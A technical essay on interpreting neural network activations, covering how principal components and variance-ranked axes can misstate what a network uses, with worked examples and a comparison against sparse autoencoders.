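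Having fewer directions affects some kinds of information more than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of several language models to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "run" for "ran", and its grammatical form, such as past tense. In the middle layers, accuracy for the dictionary form was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 from attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream. For grammatical form, it was between 0.7 and 1.0 from either source, though consistently higher from the residual stream. This makes sense geometrically, because separating thousands of words takes many more directions than separating a few grammatical forms. The residual stream also contains the original word embedding, which gives it an advantage.

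The same study found that dimensionality drops sharply in the middle layers of some models and stays stable in others. At the point of greatest compression, attention and the MLP appear to have opposite effects. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the residual stream before and after each block in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from three benchmarks. On average, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4 percent (confidence interval 1.3 to 10.6 percent) and the MLP lowered it by 6.6 percent (1.7 to 12.9 percent). Attention raised the rank and the MLP lowered it in all six combinations of model and benchmark, although the confidence intervals were wide.

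Attention raises the effective rank even though its own outputs have a low one. This is possible because effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are distributed, and an update in a single direction can make them more even. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.76, and raising the second value to 3 increases it to 2.14.

### What image classifiers separate

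Some of the directions found in image classifiers correspond to familiar concepts, such as stripes for "zebra" and graphics and tyres for "police van". In the AIhub interview, Graziani presents these results as confirmation of earlier interpretability research. They are a useful check on the method, but not independent evidence that it finds familiar concepts everywhere, because Graziani and colleagues chose these classes for comparison with the earlier studies.

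The concepts recur in a second network, ResNet50. The top vectors in its last stage responded to zebra stripes, fish fins, glassy reflections, and the tyres and logos of vans. The zebra direction seemed less sensitive to colour than in the first network, and the images that activated the "bubble" direction most strongly included groups of birds, whose round bellies may resemble bubbles.

A basis computed from fewer classes shows finer distinctions between them. Suppose two classes have average activation vectors that are 4 units apart, and the variance within each class is 1 in every direction. In a dataset split equally between the two, the difference between the averages adds 4 to the variance along the line joining them, bringing it to 5. If they are two of 1,000 equally common classes, and the other 998 averages don't vary along that line, the same difference adds 0.008, and can easily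 be lost among the differences that separate other classes.

Graziani and colleagues applied this approach to ten dog breeds that the classifier Inception v3 sometimes confuses, even in its training images. They found one concept for each breed and mapped where it was active. The maps were strongest around the dogs' heads, which look quite different in dingos (upright ears), beagles (long, drooping ears) and Old English sheepdogs (long black and white fur). The sheepdog map also did not highlight a woman in the picture.

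The beagle concept extended to the tail and paws. Graziani and colleagues think this probably helps the classifier distinguish beagles from English foxhounds, but they didn't test this explanation. A map shows where a direction is active but not which property activates it. A response around the head could depend on the ears, the fur or the shape of the muzzle. Editing one of these while leaving the others unchanged would help show which one matters.

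In another experiment, the researchers used only rugby balls and soccer balls and kept three concepts for each. The most important concept was the ball's shape for rugby balls and the stitched pattern on the surface for soccer balls, with shape second. The concepts also covered the surroundings, especially the third, which responded to players' jerseys and socks. The rugby maps highlighted tackles and hands holding the ball, while the soccer maps highlighted kicks.

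These surroundings could mislead the classifier. Players' clothing usually helps to identify the sport, but someone might hold a rugby ball while wearing a soccer kit. The maps give a reason to test whether the classifier relies on clothing, which the researchers could do by changing the clothing and checking whether the prediction changes.

All of these results come from layers near the output, where we would expect complex concepts. Klindt and colleagues found a different pattern in an early layer of ResNet50. Their cluster directions grouped images more predictably than single neurons did, and this advantage was largest when the researchers measured similarity by average colour, smaller for visual structure and smallest for object category. This suggests that the layer's clusters have more to do with colour than with what the picture shows.

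The images nearest to intermediate directions between pairs of cluster centres looked much less alike than the images nearest to the centres. This might mean that the layer represents distinct features with little of interest between them, but some decline in similarity is likely even if the underlying properties vary continuously, because clustering places its centres where similar images are concentrated.

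### Token position in GPT-2 small

In language models, the leading directions may reflect how a text is arranged instead of what it is about. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the average value at each token position explained about 97 percent of the variance along the first four directions of their Local Interaction Basis. Two of these directions trace a helix when plotted against position.

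GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its token embeddings, so position unsurprisingly has a large effect on the activations. The model needs this information to distinguish texts that contain the same words in a different order, but it can obscure differences in content. An analyst who wants to study content can subtract the average activation vector at each position before computing the axes. The remaining variance comes from differences between tokens at the same position.

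### Why a curve needs several axes

A helix shows why it can be a mistake to interpret axes one at a time. If t is the token's position, the two coordinates that go round the helix are

x = r cos(ωt) and y = r sin(ωt),

where r is the radius and ω determines how quickly it turns. Together, x and y show how far round the current turn a token is. Neither is enough alone. For example, x has the same value at 60 degrees and at 300 degrees, so it can't distinguish the two positions. A third coordinate that rises steadily with t is needed to distinguish one turn from the next.

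The choice of axes within the plane is also arbitrary. Over a whole number of turns, x and y both have a variance of r²/2 and their covariance is zero, so the two eigenvalues are equal. The data therefore determine only the plane, and it makes sense to interpret the plane as a whole rather than its individual axes.

This also affects interventions, because moving an activation vector in a straight line between opposite sides of the circle takes it through the centre, where there are no real activations. If later layers are adapted to points on the circle, the result may be poor evidence of how the model uses position. Moving the vector round the circle keeps it among activations that the model normally produces.

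Even a simple curve can take up many dimensions. Suppose eight neurons represent eight positions arranged in a ring. Each neuron has an activation of 1 at its own position, 0.5 at the two neighbouring positions and 0 elsewhere. After centring, the principal components divide up the variance as follows:

- The first two have 73 percent, and the eight positions form a circle in their plane.
- The next two have 25 percent, and the positions go round their plane twice.
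- Another two have the remaining 2 percent, and the positions go round three times.

A single quantity, position in the ring, therefore occupies six dimensions. Counting dimensions to estimate how many separate properties the layer represents would give six instead of one.

Wave-like principal components don't prove that a network computes with waves. In this example, each neuron responds to a small range of positions, and the waves appear because neighbouring positions have similar activation vectors. Any smooth representation of a ring in which similarity depends only on distance will produce these components. Smooth representations of positions along a line often produce similar waves, with some distortion at the ends.

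In this case, the neurons are easier to interpret than the principal components, because each neuron detects a particular part of the ring. By contrast, earlier research had already established that the small transformers trained on modular addition combine waves to calculate the answer. For the helix in GPT-2 small, we would need a similar test of the computation. We could, for example, rotate the activations by a fixed angle and check whether the model behaves as if its tokens had moved by the corresponding number of positions.

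### Finding unusual training images

A new basis can reveal unusual inputs that look normal when we check one neuron at a time. The four photographs from earlier sections have activation vectors (12, 6), (6, 0), (10, 2) and (8, 4). Suppose a fifth has the vector (6, 6). Each neuron has already had the value 6 for one of the four photographs, so neither value is unusual on its own. But B is usually about 6 lower than A, and here they are equal. If we keep the axes from the first four photographs, the fifth is exactly average on the sum axis but 4.24 standard deviations from the mean on the difference axis.

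We can combine all the axes into one measure, the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (u₁ᵀ(φ − μ))²/λ₁ + … + (u_dᵀ(φ − μ))²/λ_d.

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean along one axis. The distance is 1.41 for all four original photographs and 4.24 for the fifth. A search limited to the leading axis would have missed the fifth photograph, because it is unusual only along the axis with less variance.

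Graziani and colleagues search for unusual images along their concept vectors instead. They compare each image's position on a vector with the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the values, and flag 10 percent of the images outside this range for inspection. If the 10 percent refers to the outer half alone, they flag 5 percent of all images per vector. With five independent vectors, they would flag about 23 percent in total, which is the proportion they report for the training images.

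Inception v3 correctly classified 90 percent of the training images flagged by the concept vectors, compared with 93 percent of the rest. For images flagged by random neurons or directions, its accuracy was 92 percent. This matches the overall accuracy implied by the other two figures, so the random directions did no better than choosing images at random. The concept vectors found harder images, but the effect is small. We would expect about ten errors in 100 flagged images instead of eight.

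The reported counts don't fit these accuracies. The workshop paper used 1 percent of ImageNet's training images, or about 12,800. Flagging 23 percent of them gives about 2,950 images, which matches the paper's statement that the flagged set is 0.2 percent of ImageNet. But the paper reports only 184 errors among the flagged images, which would make the accuracy about 94 percent, whereas 90 percent would require about 295 errors. The paper also describes the 184 images as 1.8 percent of the training set, but they are 1.4 percent of 12,800. A sample of 10,000 images would explain the 1.8 percent, but the accuracy would still be 92 percent. The longer preprint repeats the same figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

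Graziani and colleagues also tested 1,000 validation images, which the network hadn't seen in training. They flagged 22 percent, and accuracy was 73 percent on these and 78 percent on the others. With about 220 flagged images, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers then ran five versions of the network with different neurons randomly switched off. Average prediction uncertainty was higher for the flagged images (2.13 compared with 1.96), but the researchers don't report a margin of error.

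The individual images show more clearly why the method might be useful. One flagged image was a drawing among photographs, and another had very poor resolution. A third contained both a shovel and a lawn mower, so either label would have been correct. A fourth, a close-up of two ants on a wooden surface, looked like a cliff. The classifier also mistook a blurred safety pin for a can opener, apparently because of a silver reflection.

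An analyst could find many such images more directly by listing the training examples that the model misclassifies or labels with low confidence. Graziani and colleagues don't compare their method with this simpler approach. The concept vectors could still help explain why an image is unusual. If an image has an extreme position on a vector for stripes, for example, the analyst has something specific to look for.

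## When a direction's variance misstates its role

A network can depend as heavily on a low-variance direction as on a high-variance one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using small networks and tasks they designed so that they knew in advance which features mattered and how much.

### An easy feature and a hard one

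Their basic network was a plain stack of four layers that received 32 inputs, each either 0 or 1. It had to report two things about them:

- The easy feature was the value of a single bit, A.
- The hard feature was (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2, which is 1 when an odd number of those four bits are 1. Knowing any three of the bits gives no clue to the answer.

The other inputs were noise. The researchers copied the easy bit into four inputs so that both features involved the same number of inputs, but a single copy gave similar results.

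*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features, one easy and one hard, perfectly, even for inputs it hadn't seen in training. The easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the network's penultimate layer, and the hard feature for around 5 percent. In a plot of the layer's first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. An analyst who saw only this plot might conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

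The network can be equally accurate on both features because the output weights can compensate for the difference in variance. Suppose the easy feature moves the activation vector 3 units either side of the mean along one axis, and the hard feature moves it 1 unit either side along another, so the variances are 9 and 1. If the output weights are 1 for the easy axis and 3 for the hard one, both outputs are either 3 or −3, and the network predicts both features with equal confidence.

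Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both directions. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted when it was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this vector. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every test input without changing its answer about the other, though very large moves along the hard direction changed both. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller move, which fits the variances, since a tenfold difference in variance corresponds to about a 3.2-fold difference in distance.

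### Why the hard feature has less variance

One cause is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The rest of the gap comes from the many ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is 1 by checking for "X or Y" and ruling out "X and Y", or by checking separately for "X but not Y" and "Y but not X". A measurement based only on the final answer misses much of the variance from these intermediate results. Measuring the variance explained by all four hard bits together, which have 16 possible patterns, was meant to include it, but this alone left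 a large gap. When the hard feature was also trained first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard bits explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

Rare features also had less variance. In another experiment, the network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each present in half of the inputs and the other in only 10 percent. It learned all four perfectly, but the rare ones accounted for less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. The researchers suggest that rare features receive fewer effective updates in training and so develop later. Part of the gap is simple arithmetic, however. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and moves the average activation vector by a distance D, it contributes

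p(1 − p)D²

to the total variance. A feature present in 10 percent of inputs would therefore have only 36 percent as much variance as one present in half of them, even if both moved the activations equally far.

The researchers also trained transformers to read strings of letters and report eight features in sequence, using 128 datasets with the features in random orders. Just before the output, features that the model reported earlier generally had more variance. Position made little difference in the encoder, which reads the input. Unlike the first experiment, this one doesn't compare output features within a single activation vector, because the researchers measured each feature at a different point in the sequence.

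These patterns vary too much to provide a correction factor. In image networks without residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer, colour had more variance than shape. In ResNets, which have these connections, shape had more variance, even though the networks learned colour first. Adding other objects to the pictures reversed the ResNet result. In the networks without residual connections, some combinations of optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) removed or reversed the easy feature's variance advantage by the end of training.

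All these networks were small and trained on artificial data. Lampinen and colleagues cite broadly compatible results from ResNets trained on ImageNet, but the size of the gap in the simple network may not be typical of large models.

### What the leading components leave out

The gap between a direction's variance and its role matters most when an analyst discards the less variable components. Lampinen and colleagues kept only the leading principal components of one network's penultimate layer and measured its accuracy. With two components, accuracy was perfect on the easy feature but no better than guessing on the hard one, and it stayed that low on the hard feature until they kept at least four. The average accuracy with two components would be 75 percent, and an analyst who saw only that figure could not tell that the network had completely lost the ability to identify the hard feature.

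Removing the leading components instead reduced accuracy on the easy feature first. Because the hard feature had low variance, it was more vulnerable to the removal of trailing components than of leading ones.

In a separate set of plots, the hard feature was visible along the third component when the network had one easy feature to learn. It moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components as the researchers added a second, third and fourth easy feature. The plots and the accuracy test don't agree exactly on where the hard feature appears, perhaps because they come from different trained networks. Even so, if each easy feature moves a hard one down by a component, a hard feature in a network with hundreds of easy features could be far beyond the components that people normally plot.

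The researchers think this may explain why, in earlier work on transformers, keeping only the top principal components of a model's queries and keys preserved its accuracy on familiar data but not on harder tests. The harder tests may depend on complex features with little variance, so measuring accuracy on familiar data wouldn't reveal that those features were gone.

Variance can also distort comparisons between networks. A common measure of similarity could score two networks that each computed two hard features as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. SVCCA could be equally misleading because it discards low-variance directions before comparing layers.

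### A few very large activations

A direction can also have high variance but reveal little about the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very few activations in language models can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations occur in two fixed neurons, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values stay largely constant whatever the text.

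The affected vectors also point in nearly the same direction each time. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, once these vectors appear in Qwen3-4B, their direction and length remain stable through the middle layers and across inputs. They can therefore dominate a single principal component, which then mostly distinguishes the special tokens from the rest.

Sun and colleagues describe the large values along this direction as indispensable constants that the model adds to its calculations, and find that these values draw attention towards their tokens. The direction therefore has a role, but its share of the variance doesn't indicate how much it reveals about the text.

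Listing the tokens at the far end of the leading axis makes the problem easy to spot. If nearly all of them are first tokens or punctuation marks, the next step is to remove the longest vectors and repeat the analysis. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen models. Each cut-off removed about 0.8 percent of the vectors in the early and middle layers they tested, and almost eliminated the distortion in their measurements. The similar results suggest that few vectors have intermediate lengths, so the exact cut-off hardly matters. The median is a safer reference than the mean because a few enormous vectors barely change it.

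In Pythia-1.4B, the first component accounted for 93 to 94 percent of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11 percent at the final layer. In the image transformer DINOv2, one component also accounted for 96 percent of the variance between image patches. Adding register tokens, which give the model somewhere other than background patches to store intermediate results, reduced this to about 4 percent.

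An analyst who wants to keep every token can instead remove the dominant component, but should restore it before passing the activations back into the model.

### The mix of inputs

A feature's frequency also matters after training, when an analyst chooses the inputs for the decomposition. As in the earlier example, a difference that dominates the variance in inputs from two classes can account for little of it in inputs from 1,000 classes, even though the network is the same.

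The choice of images can also change what a direction means. *Explaining Explainability* found this for concept vectors, which are trained on labelled examples. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the vector could represent stripes on the left instead of stripes in general. In a skin cancer classifier, the choice of contrasting images substantially changed a vector's meaning. Principal components don't use labelled examples, but they could also depend on location if an object nearly always appears in the same place in the images. Averaging each channel over the image would remove most of this dependence.

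A split-half check can't expose such effects, but an analyst can resample the images to change the proportions of each source or class and see which axes move. Subtracting each group's average activation vector before computing the axes also helps, because it removes axes that only distinguish one group from another and keeps those that describe differences within groups.

### Concepts that occur together

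Two concepts can merge into one axis even if the network represents them at right angles. Suppose a network represents snow along one direction and skis along another, each with a variance of 1, and their strengths have a correlation of 0.6 because they often appear in the same photographs. The covariance matrix is

[[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]].

The leading axis is halfway between the two directions and has a variance of 1.6. The other axis, with a variance of 0.4, separates photographs with only snow from those with only skis. When the two directions have equal variance, any positive correlation puts the leading axis at 45 degrees to each. If snow had a variance of 4, the leading axis would be only about 19 degrees from the snow direction.

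Ranking axes by their effect on the output doesn't separate the concepts. If the output depends only on skis, with a slope of 1, its slope along each axis is 0.71. Multiplying each slope by the standard deviation along its axis gives scores of about 0.89 for the shared axis and 0.45 for the contrast axis. An analyst who looks at the top images for the higher-ranked axis will see snow and skis together and may think the network uses both.

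Images with snow but no skis, or skis but no snow, are uncommon but useful for testing the axis. If both groups score high on it, the axis combines the two concepts. Comparing the network's outputs for the two groups then helps to show which concept the network uses. *Explaining Explainability* defines entanglement in a similar way. A vector for one concept is entangled with another concept if images that contain the other concept have higher projections onto the vector than images that don't. The paper recommends comparing the vectors for related concepts and checking whether their similarities match what people would expect. This helps only with labeled concepts.

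### Waves from smooth data

The leading components can also show a pattern that isn't in the activity of any neuron. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* derives an example from recordings of brain cells. Suppose every neuron responds with the same single bump of activity, z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small shift in time τᵢ. Its activity is

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

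where z′ is the slope of the bump.

Without the shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. The shifts add another component, shaped like z′, which is positive as the bump rises and negative as it falls, so its plot against time looks like one cycle of a wave. Smaller terms in the approximation add components with more peaks and troughs. For a bell-shaped bump, if the typical shift is 30 percent of the bump's standard deviation, the first wave-like component has roughly 4 or 5 percent as much variance as the leading one. The same could happen in a language model if t is a token's position and neurons respond to a phrase at slightly different points.

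*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses how smooth data generally tends to produce wave-like components, as in the earlier ring of eight positions. The neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn called these waves phantom oscillations. The paper also shows three datasets with the same principal components: a simple cloud of points, several separate clusters, and a drawing of a dinosaur. One therefore can't tell a dataset's structure from its principal components alone.

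*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that in a phantom oscillation, each component usually has its own frequency, and lower frequencies have more variance. In the paper's network, which had learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei, the first two components separated even from odd numbers of protons. Smoothness alone would not explain this, because it would give the least variance to a pattern that alternates at every step, which has the highest possible frequency.

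Another test is to change the number of token positions analyzed. Waves that come only from smoothness tend to stretch to fit the range, so doubling the number of positions roughly doubles their wavelength, while a real oscillation keeps the same period. An analyst can also generate artificial activations that are equally smooth but don't oscillate, and check whether they produce the same components.

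Waves can also reflect a real regularity in the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives a case in which the coordinates along the principal components are exactly sines and cosines. The paper attributes this geometry to symmetry in language statistics, so even these waves don't show that a model calculates with them.

### What ranking by effect can repair

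Variance still describes how the activations differ, and the easy feature did control one of the network's outputs. Variance can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. So a feature's variance can matter to anyone who builds another model on top of the network, even if the original network uses both features equally.

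The term "bias" is debatable, since easy and hard features require different computations. Lampinen and colleagues accept this in the 2025 paper, but argue that the analyst's conclusions are biased either way. They also reject ignoring variance. The simple network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its penultimate layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour, and weighting every direction equally would add a lot of noise.

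Ranking axes by their effect on the output is a better remedy. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, the root-mean-square score multiplies the output's slope along each axis by the standard deviation along that axis. The easy axis scores 1 × 3 and the hard axis scores 3 × 1, so they rank equally. This works because each feature has its own axis and the analyst has kept both.

A rule that keeps 90 percent of the variance would discard the hard axis before any scoring. The scores of the remaining axes would not reveal the loss, because none of those axes affects the hard output. An analyst can avoid this by scoring every axis first, as Graziani and colleagues do. If that is impractical, they can remove the discarded part of each activation vector and measure the change separately for each output and for rare groups of inputs.

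Mixing is harder to repair. Suppose the layer also has an irrelevant property with the same variance as the feature, 1. The axes in the plane spanned by the two are then arbitrary. If the decomposition returns axes at 45 degrees, each scores about 2.1 for the hard output, and the top inputs for each depend partly on the irrelevant property. If that property is equally likely to be 1 or −1, removing only one axis leaves the output correct for half of the inputs and undecided for the rest, which understates the feature's importance.

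Each axis's score shrinks further as a feature spreads over more axes. If the hard feature is spread equally over 36 axes, each scores only 0.5, and an axis representing a much less important feature could rank above them all. Summing the squared scores for a group of axes with similar variances would show that the group matters, but not which direction within it represents the feature.

Lampinen and colleagues point out a related limit of causal tests. Researchers usually test directions that they have already found with PCA, clustering or regression, so a successful test confirms those directions without ruling out others. A strong intervention can also overwhelm the effects of other features, making one mechanism look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and checking which parts the known directions fail to explain.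 In the simple network, this check would quickly show that the leading components don't account for the hard output. Nobody has a complete list of behaviours to check for a language model.

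## Comparison with sparse dictionaries

An orthogonal basis for a layer of d neurons has only d axes, so it can't give every feature its own axis if there are more than d features. The directions in a sparse dictionary don't have to be orthogonal, so there can be, and often are, many more than d of them. The dictionary describes each activation vector with only a few of these directions. For example, *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) uses 4,096 directions for a layer of 256 neurons in networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour.

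### Three features in two dimensions

Consider again three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, this time in a layer of two neurons whose activations can be negative:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each input has exactly one of the features, with a strength of 1, and the three are equally common. The mean activation is zero, so the covariance matrix is the average of f₁f₁ᵀ, f₂f₂ᵀ and f₃f₃ᵀ:

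C = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]].

This is half the identity matrix, so the variance is 0.5 in every direction and every pair of orthogonal axes fits the data equally well.

None of these pairs matches the features. If we put one axis along f₁, the three features are at 1, −0.5 and −0.5 on it. On the other axis they are at 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so the second and third features are at opposite ends although they aren't opposites.

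Unequal frequencies don't help much. If the first feature is twice as common as each of the others, the variances become about 0.56 and 0.38, and the leading axis lies along f₁. The other two features still share the second axis. Clustering the inputs at both ends of the axes could recover all three directions, but only because no two features are active together.

### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

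A sparse autoencoder can find the three directions without a separate clustering step. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the network calculates

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc.

Here x is an activation vector, each row of M is a dictionary direction of length one, c holds the strength of each direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts M and b to minimise the average of

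‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term is the squared error, which principal component analysis (PCA) also minimises. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that PCA is the best solution for an autoencoder that has two linear halves and minimises only this term. The second term is the sum of the strengths, weighted by α. The directions must keep a fixed length because the network could otherwise shrink the strengths by lengthening the directions.

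In the three-feature example, the first term is the same for both descriptions, because two orthogonal axes also reconstruct every vector exactly. The second term is smaller with f₁, f₂ and f₃ in the dictionary, because every input then needs only a single strength of 1. With two orthogonal axes (four dictionary entries, since strengths can't be negative), the strengths add up to between 1.24 and 1.29 on average, depending on the rotation. By the triangle inequality, the strengths for a vector of length one always add up to at least 1, and they reach 1 only if every direction used points exactly along the vector. The penalty therefore favours a separate entry for each feature.

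The penalty also makes the recovered strengths too small. If an input has only the first feature, at strength 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − c)² + αc, where c is the recovered strength. The minimum is at c = 1 − α/2, so with α = 0.2 the autoencoder recovers a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a common remedy, which is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input.

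Like superposition itself, a sparse dictionary works well only if overlapping features are rarely active together.

The two methods differ in several practical ways:

| | Variance-aligned basis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most d | Any number, usually more than d |
| Angles between directions | 90 degrees | Any |
| Calculation | Closed-form, from the covariance matrix | Training, which depends on settings and starting weights |
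| Description of one input | Nearly every coordinate is nonzero | A few strengths are nonzero |
| Reconstruction | Exact if we keep every direction | Approximate |

The approximation can worsen a model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with a sparse dictionary's reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

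### Scores for a small language model in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues also made an early direct comparison between sparse features and principal components. They worked mainly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, and trained dictionaries with twice as many directions. They compared 150 features from each method, using an automated test:

1. Find the 20 text fragments that activate the feature most, and show five of them to GPT-4 with the activation at each token.
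2. Ask GPT-4 for an explanation of what activates the feature.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the feature's score.

In the early layers, sparse features scored far higher on interpretability than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions and principal components. Independent components, the best of the alternatives, matched the sparse features in layer 4. In the final layer, the sparse features had hardly any advantage over the other methods. The residual stream's coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions, as we would expect in a space without a privileged basis.

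The scores of individual sparse features varied widely. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 proposed the description "actions performed by a subject or object" for the second, which did not help predict its activations. The third responded to the letter W and words beginning with it.

The test may have put principal components at a disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues set negative activations to zero for the random directions and the residual coordinates, but don't mention doing so for the components. If they kept the components' negative activations, GPT-4 explained each component using only text fragments from one end of its axis, and GPT-3.5 then had to use that explanation to predict activations at both ends.

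Dictionaries with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the number of directions doesn't explain the advantage of sparse features. A more likely cause is the difference in what PCA and sparse dictionaries look for. PCA selects directions with high variance, but across the sparse features, variance had a correlation of only 0.02 with how well GPT-4 could explain a feature. Skew, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large, had a correlation of about 0.2.

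A second experiment tested how precisely each method could change the model's behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues had Pythia-410M, a larger model, complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They also ran it on a version with a different name in place of Bob, then copied feature strengths from that run into the original one, a few features at a time. Sparse features brought the predictions close to those for the new name with fewer and smaller changes than principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lacked this advantage, so sparsity was responsible.

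Copying every principal component would exactly reproduce the new activation vectors and therefore the predictions. Copying every sparse feature leaves the original sentence's reconstruction error in place, and the sparser dictionaries ended further from the target. Sparse features are better for small, selective edits, while principal components are better for a complete replacement.

### The principal-component baseline in SAEBench

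*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types on eight measures, mostly using the middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Its baseline treated each principal component of 200 million activation vectors as a dictionary feature. This baseline reconstructs the activations perfectly, but it uses about as many nonzero numbers per token as the layer has dimensions, while the autoencoders used between 20 and about 1,000.

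A set of published autoencoders did significantly better on automated interpretability than principal components, MLP neurons and residual coordinates. In this test, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to predict which of 14 sequences, ten of them random, activate the feature. The test suits sparse features, which are either active or not. A principal component has some value for every token, so whether it counts as active depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses.

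Sparse probing, another of the measures, doesn't need explanations. Its 35 yes-or-no tasks include recognising a profession from a biography and a programming language from code. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues chose the K features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear classifier on those alone. Residual coordinates gave an accuracy of 0.65, and all the autoencoders did significantly better. Their advantage over principal components grew substantially as K rose from 1 to 5.

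Karvonen and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several features. The size of the dictionary probably contributes to their advantage too. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary of 65,000 directions offers about 28 times as many candidates as a basis. Testing an equally large set of random directions would show how much of the gain comes from searching more candidates. The advantage should also vanish at some larger K, because the full set of principal components keeps all the information in the activations, while a sparse reconstruction loses some.

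Results from other benchmarks are mixed. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output towards them. They add that PCA can do better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of where a model represents a particular variable, although simple methods that use labels usually do better than PCA.

### One component for two properties of neutrino events

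*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference for one pair of properties. The researchers analysed PolarBERT, a transformer trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event as 256 numbers, and a final stage uses them to estimate the neutrino's direction of travel. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 1,024 directions, about 16 of which are active per event.

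One sparse feature responded to bright, clean events, and another to events dominated by auxiliary pulses, which the detector doesn't fully digitise and which are more likely to be noise. The first feature separated bright, clean events from dim, auxiliary-dominated ones with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 on events matched for brightness, number of pulses and other properties. The second had an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.85 after matching. PCA's tenth component showed a similar pattern, but combined clean and auxiliary activity in one direction.

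The merger is partly justified because the two properties are largely opposite ends of one scale. An event with mostly clean pulses has few auxiliary ones. A principal component can represent this scale with positive and negative values, but a sparse autoencoder needs two directions because it can't use negative strengths. The autoencoder's split also wasn't fully reproducible. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four autoencoders from different starting weights, a version of the clean feature passed their checks in three, but the auxiliary feature passed in only one.

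The agreement between PCA and the autoencoder is perhaps the more useful result. Both found the same pattern without labels, so it probably comes from the model's representation rather than from either method. The pattern was the tenth principal component by variance, so an analyst who plotted only the first few would have missed it.

Neither description shows that the model uses the pattern. Removing the clean feature changed the average error in the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated features (0.024 degrees). Replacing the whole summary with its average moved the prediction by 56 degrees. One feature that did matter became more active with brightness but didn't reliably identify bright events. Setting it to zero raised the error on bright, clean events by 15 degrees. The researchers then trained a second final stage to predict the size of the error,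 which did depend on the clean feature. Sparse features need the same tests of output sensitivity as singular vectors, and the result depends on which output we test.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Simple methods often do better than sparse autoencoders when the concept is known in advance. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, even with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. In the other, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simple methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected them better than a sparse autoencoder. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write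 about a given concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

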